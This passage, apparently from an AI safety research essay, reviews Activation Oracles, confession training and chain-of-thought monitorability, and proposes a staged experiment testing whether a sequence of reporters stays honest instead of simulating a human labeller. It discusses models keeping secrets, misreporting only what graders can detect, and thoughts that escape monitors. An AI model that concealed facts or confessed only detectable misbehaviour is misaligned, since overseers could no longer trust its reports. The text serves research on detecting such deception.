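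Reconstructing the prompt would not have helped with Taboo, because neither the prompt nor the model's reply revealed the word. It might have helped with the coded instruction, which was in the prompt and which a reader could decode. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the best method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle. The tests used a 9-billion-parameter model for two tasks and a 70-billion-parameter model for the third, so they can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the task.

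In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The oracle identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as an existing method did. Developers with a series of predictors could ask the same kind of question about each neighbouring pair, which might warn them that a predictor had learned a new way of predicting.

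Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce false details, vague answers and text inversion in these oracles. They had a language model split the studied model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text, but plausibly answerable from the studied model's activations on that text. Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the score on their benchmark, where zero is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding their other changes raised it to 0.435.

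This way of choosing questions could be useful for the SmartVault, where developers could ask about events that people can't judge from the video so far but can judge later, such as whether an inspector will find the diamond missing the next day. A reporter that simulated a person watching today's video would get some of these questions wrong. But the labels would still come from what people eventually observe, so they would not expose a reporter that simulates the inspector, and they would miss any theft that nobody discovers.

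Even the improved oracles often give false details. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree. On Taboo, Bauer and colleagues raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% by requiring at least eight out of ten answers to match, though only 19.4% of cases met this threshold. This filters out guesses but would not filter out a human simulator's errors, which can be consistent. Bauer and colleagues also found that training an oracle further on narrow tasks never did better than a simple linear probe.

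### Reports in the model's own words

Other approaches have the model itself produce the report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model, and this persona has direct access to the model's internal states. In 2025, OpenAI trained models to confess misbehaviour. Confessions can be very useful when a model breaks a rule in a way that somebody can check. But a grader can reward honesty only about misbehaviour it can detect. A model that confessed exactly what the grader would discover would do as well in training as one that confessed everything, so confession training has the same two possible solutions as training a reporter.

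OpenAI also said in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, was less monitorable. A chain of thought is text that a model writes while working on a problem, so a fact can influence the model's answer without appearing in that text. A reporter reads the model's activations instead, so it becomes more valuable when chains of thought are less informative, but this doesn't show whether the reporter would be honest.

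### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments updates a reporter from one predictor to the next while penalizing changes to the reporter. A test of the whole strategy could use a simulated vault, run by a program that always tracks the diamond's true location.

1. They train a predictor on the simulated camera's videos and save thirty checkpoints. The videos include several ways of faking the picture, some much harder to learn than others.
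2. At each checkpoint, they use the true location of the diamond to estimate which thefts the predictor represents. A reporter can't be blamed for missing the rest.
3. They write a second program to play the human labeller. It labels every case correctly unless someone has faked the picture in a way it doesn't know about.
4. They train the first reporter on cases that the labeller gets right, then update it at each checkpoint under a penalty on change.
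5. They test the last reporter on thefts that the predictor represents and the labeller misses.

An honest reporter would report all of these thefts, and a human simulator would report none. Because the labeller is a program, the researchers could also compute exactly what a simulator would say in each case and compare it with the reporter's answers. Reporters trained in other ways would serve as controls.

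| How researchers train the last reporter | Starting point | Penalty | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | Previous reporter | Change since the previous reporter | – |
| From scratch | Random parameters | Total complexity | Whether the sequence helps at all |
| In sequence, unpenalised | Previous reporter | None | Whether the penalty matters, or only the order of training |
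| In one jump | First reporter | Change since the first reporter | Whether intermediate predictors matter |
| From a dishonest start | A deliberately trained simulator | Change since the previous reporter | Whether the first reporter decides the outcome |

The test is informative only if the reporter trained from scratch fails. On the benchmark with Alice and Bob, probes trained from scratch recovered most of the gap and did better on more capable models, so a sequence would have had little to improve. The researchers would have to make the labeller easier to imitate, or the predictor harder to translate, until training from scratch produced an honest reporter for the first predictor and a simulator for the last. Finding this crossover would be useful because the argument against training a single reporter depends on it. If nobody could produce one even in an environment designed to produce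 it, the sequence would look much less necessary.

They would also have to decide what counts as the reporter. An Activation Oracle is a modified copy of the model it reads. If the researchers made each new oracle from the latest predictor and penalised only changes to the additional parameters, the rest of the oracle could change without penalty. Using the same base model for every reporter would avoid this.

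A second version could test ARC's counterexample. Partway through training, the researchers would add events that the predictor's existing method handles badly, hoping the predictor learns a second method alongside the first. They would then repeat the sequence with 10, 30 and 100 checkpoints. If the counterexample applies, the last reporter will miss the thefts that only the new method represents, however many checkpoints they use. If more checkpoints help, the reporter could probably learn the new translation in pieces.

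A cheaper version could use the Pythia language models, whose checkpoints are public and which Mallen and colleagues already used. It would need a new character who answers easy questions correctly and hard ones by a wrong rule. Computation shouldn't be the obstacle, because Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 GPU-hours to train an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters. A sequence of thirty would therefore take about 300, even if every update took as long as training from scratch.
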